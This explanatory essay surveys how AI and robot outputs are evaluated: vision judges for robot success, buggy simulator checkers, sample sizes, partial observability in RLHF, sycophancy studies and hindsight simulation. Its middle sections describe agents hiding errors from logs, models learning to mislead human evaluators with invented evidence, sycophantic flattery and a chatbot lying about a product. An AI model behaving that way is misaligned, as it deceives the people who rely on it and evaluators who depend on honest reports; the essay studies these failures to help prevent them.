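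Judges have improved since then. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,301 real recordings from 23 sources. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether the robot completed the task with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. One open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 75% on FailBench and 74% on RoboGrade, so the newer test doesn't seem much easier, and most of the gain probably comes from better models. The comparison is rough, because RoboGrade also gives the judge a checklist of subtasks and every available camera view.

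The 89.7% may be somewhat too high, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the reference answers from the same recordings and people reviewed only about half of those answers. If a recording doesn't show what went wrong, both models could miss it and still count as agreeing. The assembly recordings that the judges failed on in FailBench also remain difficult. RoboGrade includes recordings from the same source, and every judge's scores for them were off by more than a point on average, on a quality scale from 0 to 5.

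*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on new recordings of a low-cost arm that also appeared in the training data. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not in this training data, it fell to 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%. The specialised training helped only with the familiar arm. Chen looked at the test sets while developing the model, so these scores may be a little high.

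So the best current judges are right about 95% of the time on a familiar robot, about 90% on a broad mixture with good camera coverage, and possibly much less in an unfamiliar laboratory. The table gives the share of reported successes that are real, assuming the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures.

| Attempts that really succeed | Judge right 77% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time |
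|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 32% |
| 20% | 46% | 69% |
| 50% | 77% | 90% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% |

Verdicts on whether a robot succeeded are least reliable when the robot is still bad at the task, which is when someone training it needs them most. A tendency to declare success makes them even less reliable, because more failures are counted as successes for the same balanced accuracy.

Chen also took one clip from each of 200 public robot datasets and had one person label them. For 65 clips, that person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135, an accuracy of 93.3%, but those 126 are only 63% of the full 200. The people who filmed the 65 unclear clips may have known how each attempt ended, but the recordings didn't show it.

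### Looking for false successes with other sensors

If a camera can't show whether a peg is in its hole, data from the robot's joints might, since an arm moves differently when something blocks it. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested this in simulation with a pair of robot arms that either passed a cube from one to the other or put a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. The robot had a simple success check that used only joint data. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that passed this check, but 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had actually failed.

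Bedi then trained two detectors to find them. One used the speeds of the 12 arm joints. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in the final camera image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint speeds | False successes caught from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

Bedi calls the joint figures optimistic upper bounds. The simulator had no sensor noise, so the detector could use differences in speed of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensor noise would hide. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's movements carried information about the peg that they might not carry with another controller.

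Bedi's detector scored 94% on peg insertion, while the general-purpose judges in FailBench did little better than guessing on assembly. The detector was trained on the same task it later judged, using the same simulated camera and correct answers from the simulator. A general-purpose judge gets an instruction and a video of a workbench it has never seen. The image may well show whether the robot succeeded, but a judge needs labelled examples of that particular task to learn to recognize success. On a real robot, someone first has to get those labels another way, perhaps by tugging on the peg.

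### Faulty success checkers

Success should be easy to check in a simulator, which records exactly where every object is. Most simulated benchmarks use a success checker, a short program that reads the state of the scene and returns success or failure. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks.

A language model compared each instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations in which the two would disagree. It then wrote programs to create these situations in the simulator and ran the original checker on them. A second model, which never saw the code, looked at pictures from several angles and decided whether the checker was wrong. This process found 61 defects in 49 tasks, about a third of all the tasks. In 40 cases the checker accepted an attempt that did not follow the instruction, and in 21 it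 rejected one that did. Two people examined all 61 and agreed that the checker was wrong each time.

One checker for a bottle-shaking task passed the robot if it lifted the bottle three centimetres. Another counted a mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper was still holding it 21 centimetres above, because it checked only that the gripper had received the command to open, not that it had opened. A third rejected a digit 8 for being upside down, although an 8 looks almost the same either way up.

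Errors like these can go unnoticed because people usually test a checker by seeing whether it accepts an expert demonstration. An expert demonstrating how to shake a bottle lifts it and shakes it, so a checker that looks only for lifting gives the right answer. Trained policies stop halfway or finish in unexpected ways, and nobody had tested the checker on those cases. Software tests can be faulty in much the same way.

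Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and used them to rescore attempts by published policies. The verdict changed on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The effect could be much larger on a single task. In one, the robot had to press a bell, and the old checker counted an attempt as a success even if the gripper stopped just above it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, while all the successes of another policy, LingBot-VA, still counted.

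Anyone who looked at the pictures could see that the mouse was in mid-air. These visible failures probably lasted because people read the success rates without watching many of the attempts. That is also a problem for the objection, since visible errors are easy to catch only if someone looks.

### When the task is done but the person is not satisfied

Finishing the task is only part of what a person wants from a robot. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities make 612 pairwise comparisons of robot policies. The evaluators chose their own tasks and did not know which policy was which. They scored each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, picked the policy they preferred and explained why.

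In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator either preferred one robot despite equal scores or preferred the one with the lower score. In one case, both robots took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that set it on the table beside the bowl, calling this "the more natural thing to do". In another, both robots put down a cup, but one then returned to its starting position while the other kept grabbing at the cup.

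Progress agreed with preference in the other 89%, so completion is a good guide for now. It may become less reliable as robots improve, because when both robots finish the task, their scores are equal and any preference the evaluator has must be based on something else.

In RoboGrade, the robot caused some harm, such as a collision or a spill, had to retry a step, or both in 38.9% of successful attempts, and a success label can leave this out. Judges are much worse at detecting these problems than at recognising completion. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.7% on completion, but its balanced accuracy was 57.1% on how serious the worst harm was and 58.4% on the number of retries. It was right on over 93% of the clips with no harm or no retries, but on only 34.1% of those with severe harm or at least three retries. The scoring was strict, because the judge also had to place each event within about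 three seconds of the right moment. Two human annotators who compared 200 pairs of attempts also sometimes missed a brief collision or retry, and they agreed on which attempt was better 88% of the time.

These details can affect training. In a simulated pick-and-place experiment, the researchers trained one policy on randomly chosen successful attempts and another on the attempts with the highest quality scores. Each collision or retry lowered an attempt's score. With the smallest training set, the first policy had a harmful event in 40.1% of test runs and the second in 31.9%. The simulator supplied the quality scores, so the experiment does not show that a judge watching video could pick the same attempts.

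People's judgments also differ from the quality score in how much a small mishap matters. Navasardyan and colleagues looked at pairs of successful attempts that RoboArena's evaluators had called equally good. A score based on progress alone also rated 83% of these pairs as equal, while the quality score did so for only 35%. Apparently the evaluators often didn't mind a light bump or a second try. Someone with fragile china on the table might mind a great deal, and even a perfect video of the bump can't show whether the robot is working for someone like that.

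### How well people judge success

People with a clear definition of success judge robot attempts far better than current models do. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, covers tasks from turning a mug the right way up to coring an apple. Evaluators watched the robot and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had grasped the apple and whether it had dropped it. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world attempts. The two groups disagreed on 2.31% of the success verdicts and 6.25% of the questions overall.

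If the error rate is 2.31% and a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, about 91% of its recorded successes would be real, compared with 46% and 69% for the two judges in the table. The true error rate could be higher, because two people can make the same mistake. The Toyota evaluators also had the advantage of written questions for each task and of watching the robot at work, while Chen's labeller had only other people's videos.

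Achieving this reliability takes people's time. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent systems that learn by trial and error on real robots still depend on people to say how each attempt went. Its examples include π∗0.6, the system that folds shirts and makes espresso. RoboJev, by contrast, costs about 19 cents in computing for every 1,000 verdicts.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

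A reliable verdict on one attempt reveals little about how good a policy is. To find out whether a change to the reward function has improved the robot, someone has to compare two success rates, and luck affects both. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of attempts needed with each policy is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values reflect how much risk of error the researcher accepts. Researchers usually choose a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real one. This makes the z values 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

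- To tell 50% from 80%, n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 36 attempts per policy.
- To tell 50% from 60%, n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385.

The number of attempts needed to tell two policies apart grows with the inverse square of the difference in their success rates, so detecting a difference a third as large takes roughly ten times as many attempts. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real attempts. With 25 attempts per policy, they can reliably distinguish a 50% success rate only from a rate of about 85% or more. The Toyota researchers ran 50 attempts per policy for each real-world task and condition, enough to distinguish 50% from about 76%.

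How much work this takes depends on the task. Running 385 attempts with each of two policies takes a little over three hours if each attempt lasts 15 seconds, as in the 2017 cup study. It takes up to 43 hours for folding a T-shirt, for which Amin and colleagues set a time limit of 200 seconds, and somebody has to crumple the shirt before each of the 770 attempts.

An unreliable judge makes the comparison harder. If it is right with probability a on both successes and failures, a true success rate of p appears as

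(1 − a) + (2a − 1)p

With a = 0.77, success rates of 50% and 60% appear as 50% and 55.4%. The difference shrinks by almost half, and the number of attempts needed with each policy rises from 385 to about 1,340. With a = 0.9, each policy needs about 605 attempts. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a mediocre judge, but only if it makes the same kinds of mistakes about both policies. The bell checker counted many presses that never happened for X-VLA and none for LingBot-VA, so more attempts would only have made the wrong comparison look more certain.

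### Which robot tasks fit the premise

The premise fits tasks that end with objects at rest in plain view and have success criteria written in advance, such as leaving a folded shirt in the right corner of the table or putting a block in a bin. People rarely disagree about such results, and the better models can judge many of them. The 2017 grasping task would nearly have fit too if the raters had had a second camera.

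Success is hard to see in tasks that depend on contact, such as seating a peg, plugging in a cable or tightening a screw. In many of these tasks it is still easy to confirm, because someone can pull on the cable or switch on the lamp at the other end. Other sensors might also help. Four of the sources in FailBench include force or sound recordings, but none of the judges used them. However, someone has to devise a suitable test for each task, and a video of only the finished job can't replace that test.

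A robot's success is hardest to see when the way it does the job matters, as when it helps a frail person out of a chair or clears someone's best china from a table. The final scene may look perfect even if the robot was rough or frightening, so an evaluator has to watch the whole attempt and know what that particular person minds.

Preference inference is most useful for these tasks. If the only goal is to put a block in a bin, a programmer can write a success checker and has little need to infer a reward from anybody's behaviour. In the 2017 cup study, the arm could move the cup across the table from the start, but it had to learn how the person wanted the cup carried.

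## What happens when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

An evaluator who sees only part of an outcome has to guess the rest, for example when a gripper blocks the camera or a program's log leaves out an error. Random mistakes do limited damage because they mostly cancel out over many ratings. But if the mistakes always favour the same kind of attempt, training pushes the system towards attempts of that kind.

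### Noisy ratings and hidden failures

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts. A success is worth +1 and a failure −1, so the true average is 0. A careless evaluator sees every outcome but randomly gives the opposite rating 20% of the time. The agent still averages 0, and it can raise that average only by succeeding more often. As with an unreliable judge of robot attempts, the mistakes shrink the difference between the average ratings of a good policy and a bad one, and collecting more ratings makes up for that.

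A second evaluator judges what it sees without error, but it sees only what the agent reports. When the agent reports nothing, this evaluator assumes a 0.8 probability that the agent succeeded, so the agent earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

- An agent that reports everything averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.
- An agent that reports its successes and leaves out its failures averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

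The true value is 0 either way, and more ratings wouldn't correct the error. An agent that reported everything would have to succeed 90% of the time to score 0.8.

This can happen even if the evaluator's beliefs are accurate before training. Suppose the untrained agent sometimes forgot to report its results. In 100 attempts, it reported 10 successes and 40 failures, and left 40 successes and 10 failures unreported. Since 80% of the unreported attempts were successes, an evaluator that scores a success as 1 and a failure as −1 rates each unreported attempt 0.6. The ratings then add up to 10 − 40 + 50 × 0.6 = 0, which is correct. But a failure earns −1 if the agent reports it and 0.6 if it doesn't, so training teaches the agent not to report failures. The share of successes among unreported attempts then falls, and 0.6 becomes too high a rating.

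An evaluator who knows the agent's new reporting policy can remove the gain. If the agent reports every success and no failures, silence means failure and should be rated −1, so the average returns to 0. If the agent never reports anything, an evaluator who knows that it succeeds half the time rates every silence 0, so the average is again 0. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If evaluators know the exact policy and how the environment works, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their average rating equals the true value, even if they see nothing. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic. The policy keeps changing during training, and nobody can determine it by inspecting the neural network.

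### A model of partly observed outcomes

Lang and colleagues modify the noisily rational choice model so that the evaluator sees observations, such as lines in a log, instead of the states that produced them. For each trajectory, the evaluator averages the rewards of all the state sequences that might have produced those observations, weighted by how likely each seems. That average replaces the true reward in the choice formula. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with enough data it learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator and trains the policy to look as good as possible.

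One of their examples is an agent that installs a graphics card's drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point from the evaluator's score. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

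| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors. It would select honest logging only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a failure had been hidden.

Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. The trained policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more than the truly best policy does, so it looks better. The term describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and doesn't require the agent to intend it. In another of their examples, a policy conceals bad luck it couldn't control.

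The other failure is **overjustification**, where the agent gives up some real value so that the evaluator doesn't underestimate it. In this example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1, again with even odds. By default the log records only failures. The agent can ask for a detailed log that proves success, but the evaluator doesn't want to read it. If reading it takes away 1 point, the detailed log lowers the value of attempting the installation from 2 to 1.5. An evaluator who thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time will still prefer the detailed log, so the agent learns to produce unwanted proof. If the evaluator is too trusting and puts the chance at 90%, the policy that looks best is not to install NumPy, because the agent gets most of the credit for success without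 trying.

Their main theorem covers cases where the same state always produces the same observation. If the policy that RLHF favours isn't truly the best one, then compared with the best one it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

average overestimation − average underestimation = how good it looks − how good it is

The policy that training favours looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. It therefore has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. Lang and colleagues also give a case where the best available action looks better than it is, so overestimation doesn't always mean that a policy is bad.

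### When feedback can reveal the true reward

The problem arises partly because ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees the whole outcome. A learning program given an accurate account of what the evaluator saw and believed could try to infer the true reward from the evaluator's feedback. Whether this works depends on how the observations differ from what actually happened.

If the evaluator's observations are only noisy, a program can usually still learn which option is better. Lang and colleagues give an example with two options whose true rewards are −1 and 2. The evaluator mistakes each for the other a third of the time, and knows this. This evaluator picks the better option in about 58% of comparisons, against 95% with a clear view. A program that ignored the noise would estimate a reward difference of about 0.3 instead of 3, but still rank the options correctly. A program given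 the error rate would recover the full difference from enough comparisons.

When two of three options look identical to the evaluator, the answers reveal only the pair's average reward, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, true rewards of −5 and 3 would produce the same answers as rewards of 3 and −5, or 20 and −22. Some reward functions that fit all the answers will therefore rank the worst option first. More data can't help, because the evaluator would give the same answers whichever of these reward functions was true.

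In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent arranged to hide errors, so the feedback can't show how the evaluator would value the two cases separately. In the NumPy example, the true reward can be recovered even though part of the outcome is hidden, because each state must carry the same reward in every trajectory that passes through it, and only one set of values fits all the feedback. Hiding part of an outcome therefore makes the reward ambiguous only in some tasks, so someone has to check each task.

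Lang and colleagues tested both methods on four versions of the software examples, with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account chose the right policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback still fit several reward functions. They also proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in describing the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the reward.

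Each of these examples has only a handful of states. When a person reads a log of several thousand lines, nobody can write down a probability for every possible history, and people don't think that way anyway. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler description, in which the evaluator has a rough idea of how strongly each of several features was present. If someone praises the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp, the learning program should treat the praise as approval of the grasp the person believed they saw. This work is also theoretical, and it still needs a good account of what the person believed.

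### An experiment with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in real evaluators, using two tasks for which the researchers had reference answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed all its benchmark tests, 34 on average.

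For the questions, they trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming they lacked enough human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

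Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
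|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reanalyses the results, reports a fall of 1.8 points for the questions with the general reward. In the worst case, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

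The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first one.

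When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness went up and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. This suggests the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The result fits the theory well, because a 5,000-token passage takes around fifteen minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes sees only part of what matters.

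### Objections to the experiment

The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and one of them was Llama 2, from 2023. The strongest objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that it cut the passages to under 500 tokens before giving them to the model. They estimate that about 87% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, training can only make its answers sound more convincing. When the three researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

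They then gave the full passage to both the model and the judge, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Their explanation is incomplete, however. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text, but when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the hacking didn't return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have helped prevent the hacking. They also reran only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. In programming, the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

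Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the passage from the judge to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers with limited computing power shorten inputs the same way. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither point.

The critique most weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default, and the question-answering figures are no longer good evidence for that claim. The experiment is still useful evidence about hidden outcomes, because a judge who never sees the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator with partial information. Training against that judge produced answers that fooled people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it. The critique does less to weaken the programming result,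 but the reward there came from two simple tests, not from anyone's ratings.

Other recent papers point to the same conclusion but do not repeat the human study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to the truth of what they write, which leads to empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims as well as flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the reward and then into a model's behaviour.

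### What more time, better tools and fuller views would buy

A natural reply is that developers can give evaluators better conditions. The model of Lang and colleagues helps to predict which improvements would work.

More time helps if the information the evaluator missed is in the material provided. It should help a lot with the passages, since people without a time limit supplied the reference answers. It doesn't help if the agent has removed the error message from a log.

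A tool helps if it lets the evaluator see a difference in value between two outcomes that used to look the same. The white lines that OpenAI added to its grasping scene did this. The students in the programming study also had a tool, since they could run any test they liked, but their simple tests couldn't tell a correct program apart from one that only handled simple inputs.

Telling evaluators to be more suspicious is easier, but works less well. In the reporting example, suppose the evaluator thinks silence means success with probability q. A hidden failure scores 2q − 1 and a reported one scores −1, so hiding scores higher whenever q is above zero. Suspicion can also teach the agent to make worse choices. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the agent is hiding a failure when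 the log shows none will mark it down for stopping. The agent learns to attempt the installation anyway and log the likely failure, which has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

In some tasks, no way of answering comparisons will work unless the evaluator sees more of the outcome. Lang and colleagues describe one that amounts to a choice between doing a job properly, which occasionally fails visibly, and faking it, which always looks fine. If the evaluator favours results that look fine, the agent fakes the job, because faking produces those results more reliably. If the evaluator marks them down, the agent does neither.

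As a compromise, the evaluator can fully check a sample of attempts. In the reporting example, if the evaluator checks one silent attempt in ten, reporting a failure becomes the better choice only when a hidden failure loses the agent more than 15.4 points on discovery. If the evaluator checks half of them, 2.6 points is enough. The checks also show how often silent attempts succeed, so the evaluator can correct the rating for the attempts that nobody checks. They have to continue throughout training because the agent's behavior changes. They also require an outcome that somebody can inspect in full at the time, or can wait for or simulate, as in hindsight feedback.

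Evaluators could also ask the agent what happened. Lang and colleagues think this would help if the answers were reliable, but getting an agent to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem. Their model leaves out what the agent tells the evaluator. They give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the money is growing.

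## How to judge advice

Advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. A savings assistant may recommend a sound investment in wording that the customer misunderstands, or a poor one that the customer sensibly ignores. The person has to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it, and that decision then has consequences for them. The five main ways of judging advice apply to different points in this process.

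| Check | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user rates the answer at once | How good the advice looks | A click | Whatever the user can't tell from reading it |
| An expert grades the answer | Whether the advice is sound on paper | Some minutes of an expert's time | What the user understands and does |
| The user rates it later | How things turned out, in the user's view | Waiting, and keeping in touch with people | What would have happened without the advice |
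| A model simulates the consequences | How things would probably turn out | Computing time | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Researchers run a randomised trial | The average effect of the advice | Hundreds or thousands of people, for weeks or years | Effects on one particular person, and outcomes nobody measured |

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the advice. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them too large to be luck must come from the advice.

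### Rating the answer at once

People who ask for advice can easily tell whether the answer is clear and friendly, but they have trouble judging whether it is right because they lack the knowledge they are asking for. A model trained on their immediate ratings may therefore learn to please them.

This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily). The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

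The company's standard tests had looked good beforehand, and so had an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users liked it. An A/B test is normally a kind of randomised trial, and the value of a trial depends on the outcome it measures. This one measured approval, which the update did win. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

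OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The episode also counts partly against the objection, because anyone who read enough of the text could see the flattery, and the company recognised the problem within two days of the full release.

Flattery can be harder to spot than that. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng and colleagues put questions about personal conflicts to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Some questions came from existing collections. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and in each case the forum's readers had agreed that they had. On these two sets, the models endorsed the user 49% more often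 than people did, so if people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. When the researchers described harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

The models' responses rarely stated outright that the user was right. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The response was that this, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

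Cheng and colleagues then had more than 2,400 people discuss a conflict with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the agreeable model were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Participants rated the two kinds of model as equally objective. One of the researchers said in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) that a more neutral tone made no difference as long as the content stayed the same. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the model sound less gushing.

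Immediate ratings would be higher for the agreeable model here, although it made people less willing to repair a relationship. The study doesn't show whether any relationship suffered, because the researchers recorded only what people intended to do. The forum's verdict is also just one group's opinion, based on one side of the story.

### Having an expert grade the answer

An expert is much harder to fool. A doctor who reads a chatbot's reply about a sudden headache will notice if it doesn't mention bleeding on the brain, but the patient has to act on the reply.

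*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose a level of care and name the relevant conditions. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

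The models knew far more than their users ended up knowing.

| Stage | Cases in which at least one relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario by itself | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| The model talks to a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used the models. The models by themselves chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. The people who used them chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

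Some of the loss occurred because people didn't know which symptoms mattered. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message left out information the model needed. Further loss occurred in the models' replies and in how people used them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be right. Bean and colleagues note in a summary of the work that small changes of wording also mattered, such as whether somebody said that a headache had developed "suddenly". Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

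An expert grading the models' own answers to the full written scenarios would have rated them highly for diagnosis, yet people who used those models did worse at diagnosis than people who used a search engine. The expert would do better to grade the user's final decision, which is in effect what this trial did. Even that doesn't measure the outcome, since none of the participants was actually ill. The models also date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, whose questions to users may be better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people who use them will do better too.

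### Foresight and hindsight

Neither the user's click nor the expert's grade waits for the outcome, so both depend on a prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out formally why this matters when a system trains on the ratings. They define the value of advice as the person's utility after the conversation ends at time k:

U = Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

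Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the person does, and r is the reward given the person's preferences θ. γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards, and N is the horizon. The person can't observe any of this sum when the conversation ends, so there are two ways to estimate it:

- **Foresight value** is the expected utility according to what the person believes after the conversation.
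- **Hindsight value** is the expected utility according to a world model, a program that predicts what will happen, which has not seen the conversation.

The chatbot helped form the person's beliefs, so it can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic, whereas raising the hindsight value requires changing what the person does.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the shop has none. A suitable television at the lowest price would be worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of the sets has 8K and the customer believes it with 90% confidence, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie, while training on hindsight rewards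 the truth. In the theory of hidden outcomes from Lang and colleagues, the evaluator can't see something that has already happened. Here the outcome hasn't happened yet, so even a complete view of the present would not be enough.

Liang and colleagues also prove how much an evaluator can miss by stopping after N steps. The error in the difference between two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

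This limit shrinks exponentially as N grows, but for slow outcomes it can still take a very long time to become small. A customer knows almost everything about a television on the day it arrives, but a mortgage takes much longer to judge. For a mortgage with one step per month, γ = 0.99 and monthly rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference between two policies is 100. After a year of hindsight the error could still be as large as 88, and the limit takes 25 years to fall to about 5.

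Since nobody can wait 25 years to train a chatbot, Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. In their method, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS),

1. a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision,
2. a world model works out what the customer then discovers, for example that the television has no 8K picture,
3. an evaluator who has seen this discovery compares two such episodes and picks the better one,
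4. the chatbot trains on these choices.

The researchers tried this in an online marketplace, in restaurant recommendation and in advice about online courses. Each time, the customer had three options, and only the chatbot could see the options' eight features. The utility scale was the same as in the television example, except that a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a television when a suitable one was available for $1,438 scored 0.77.

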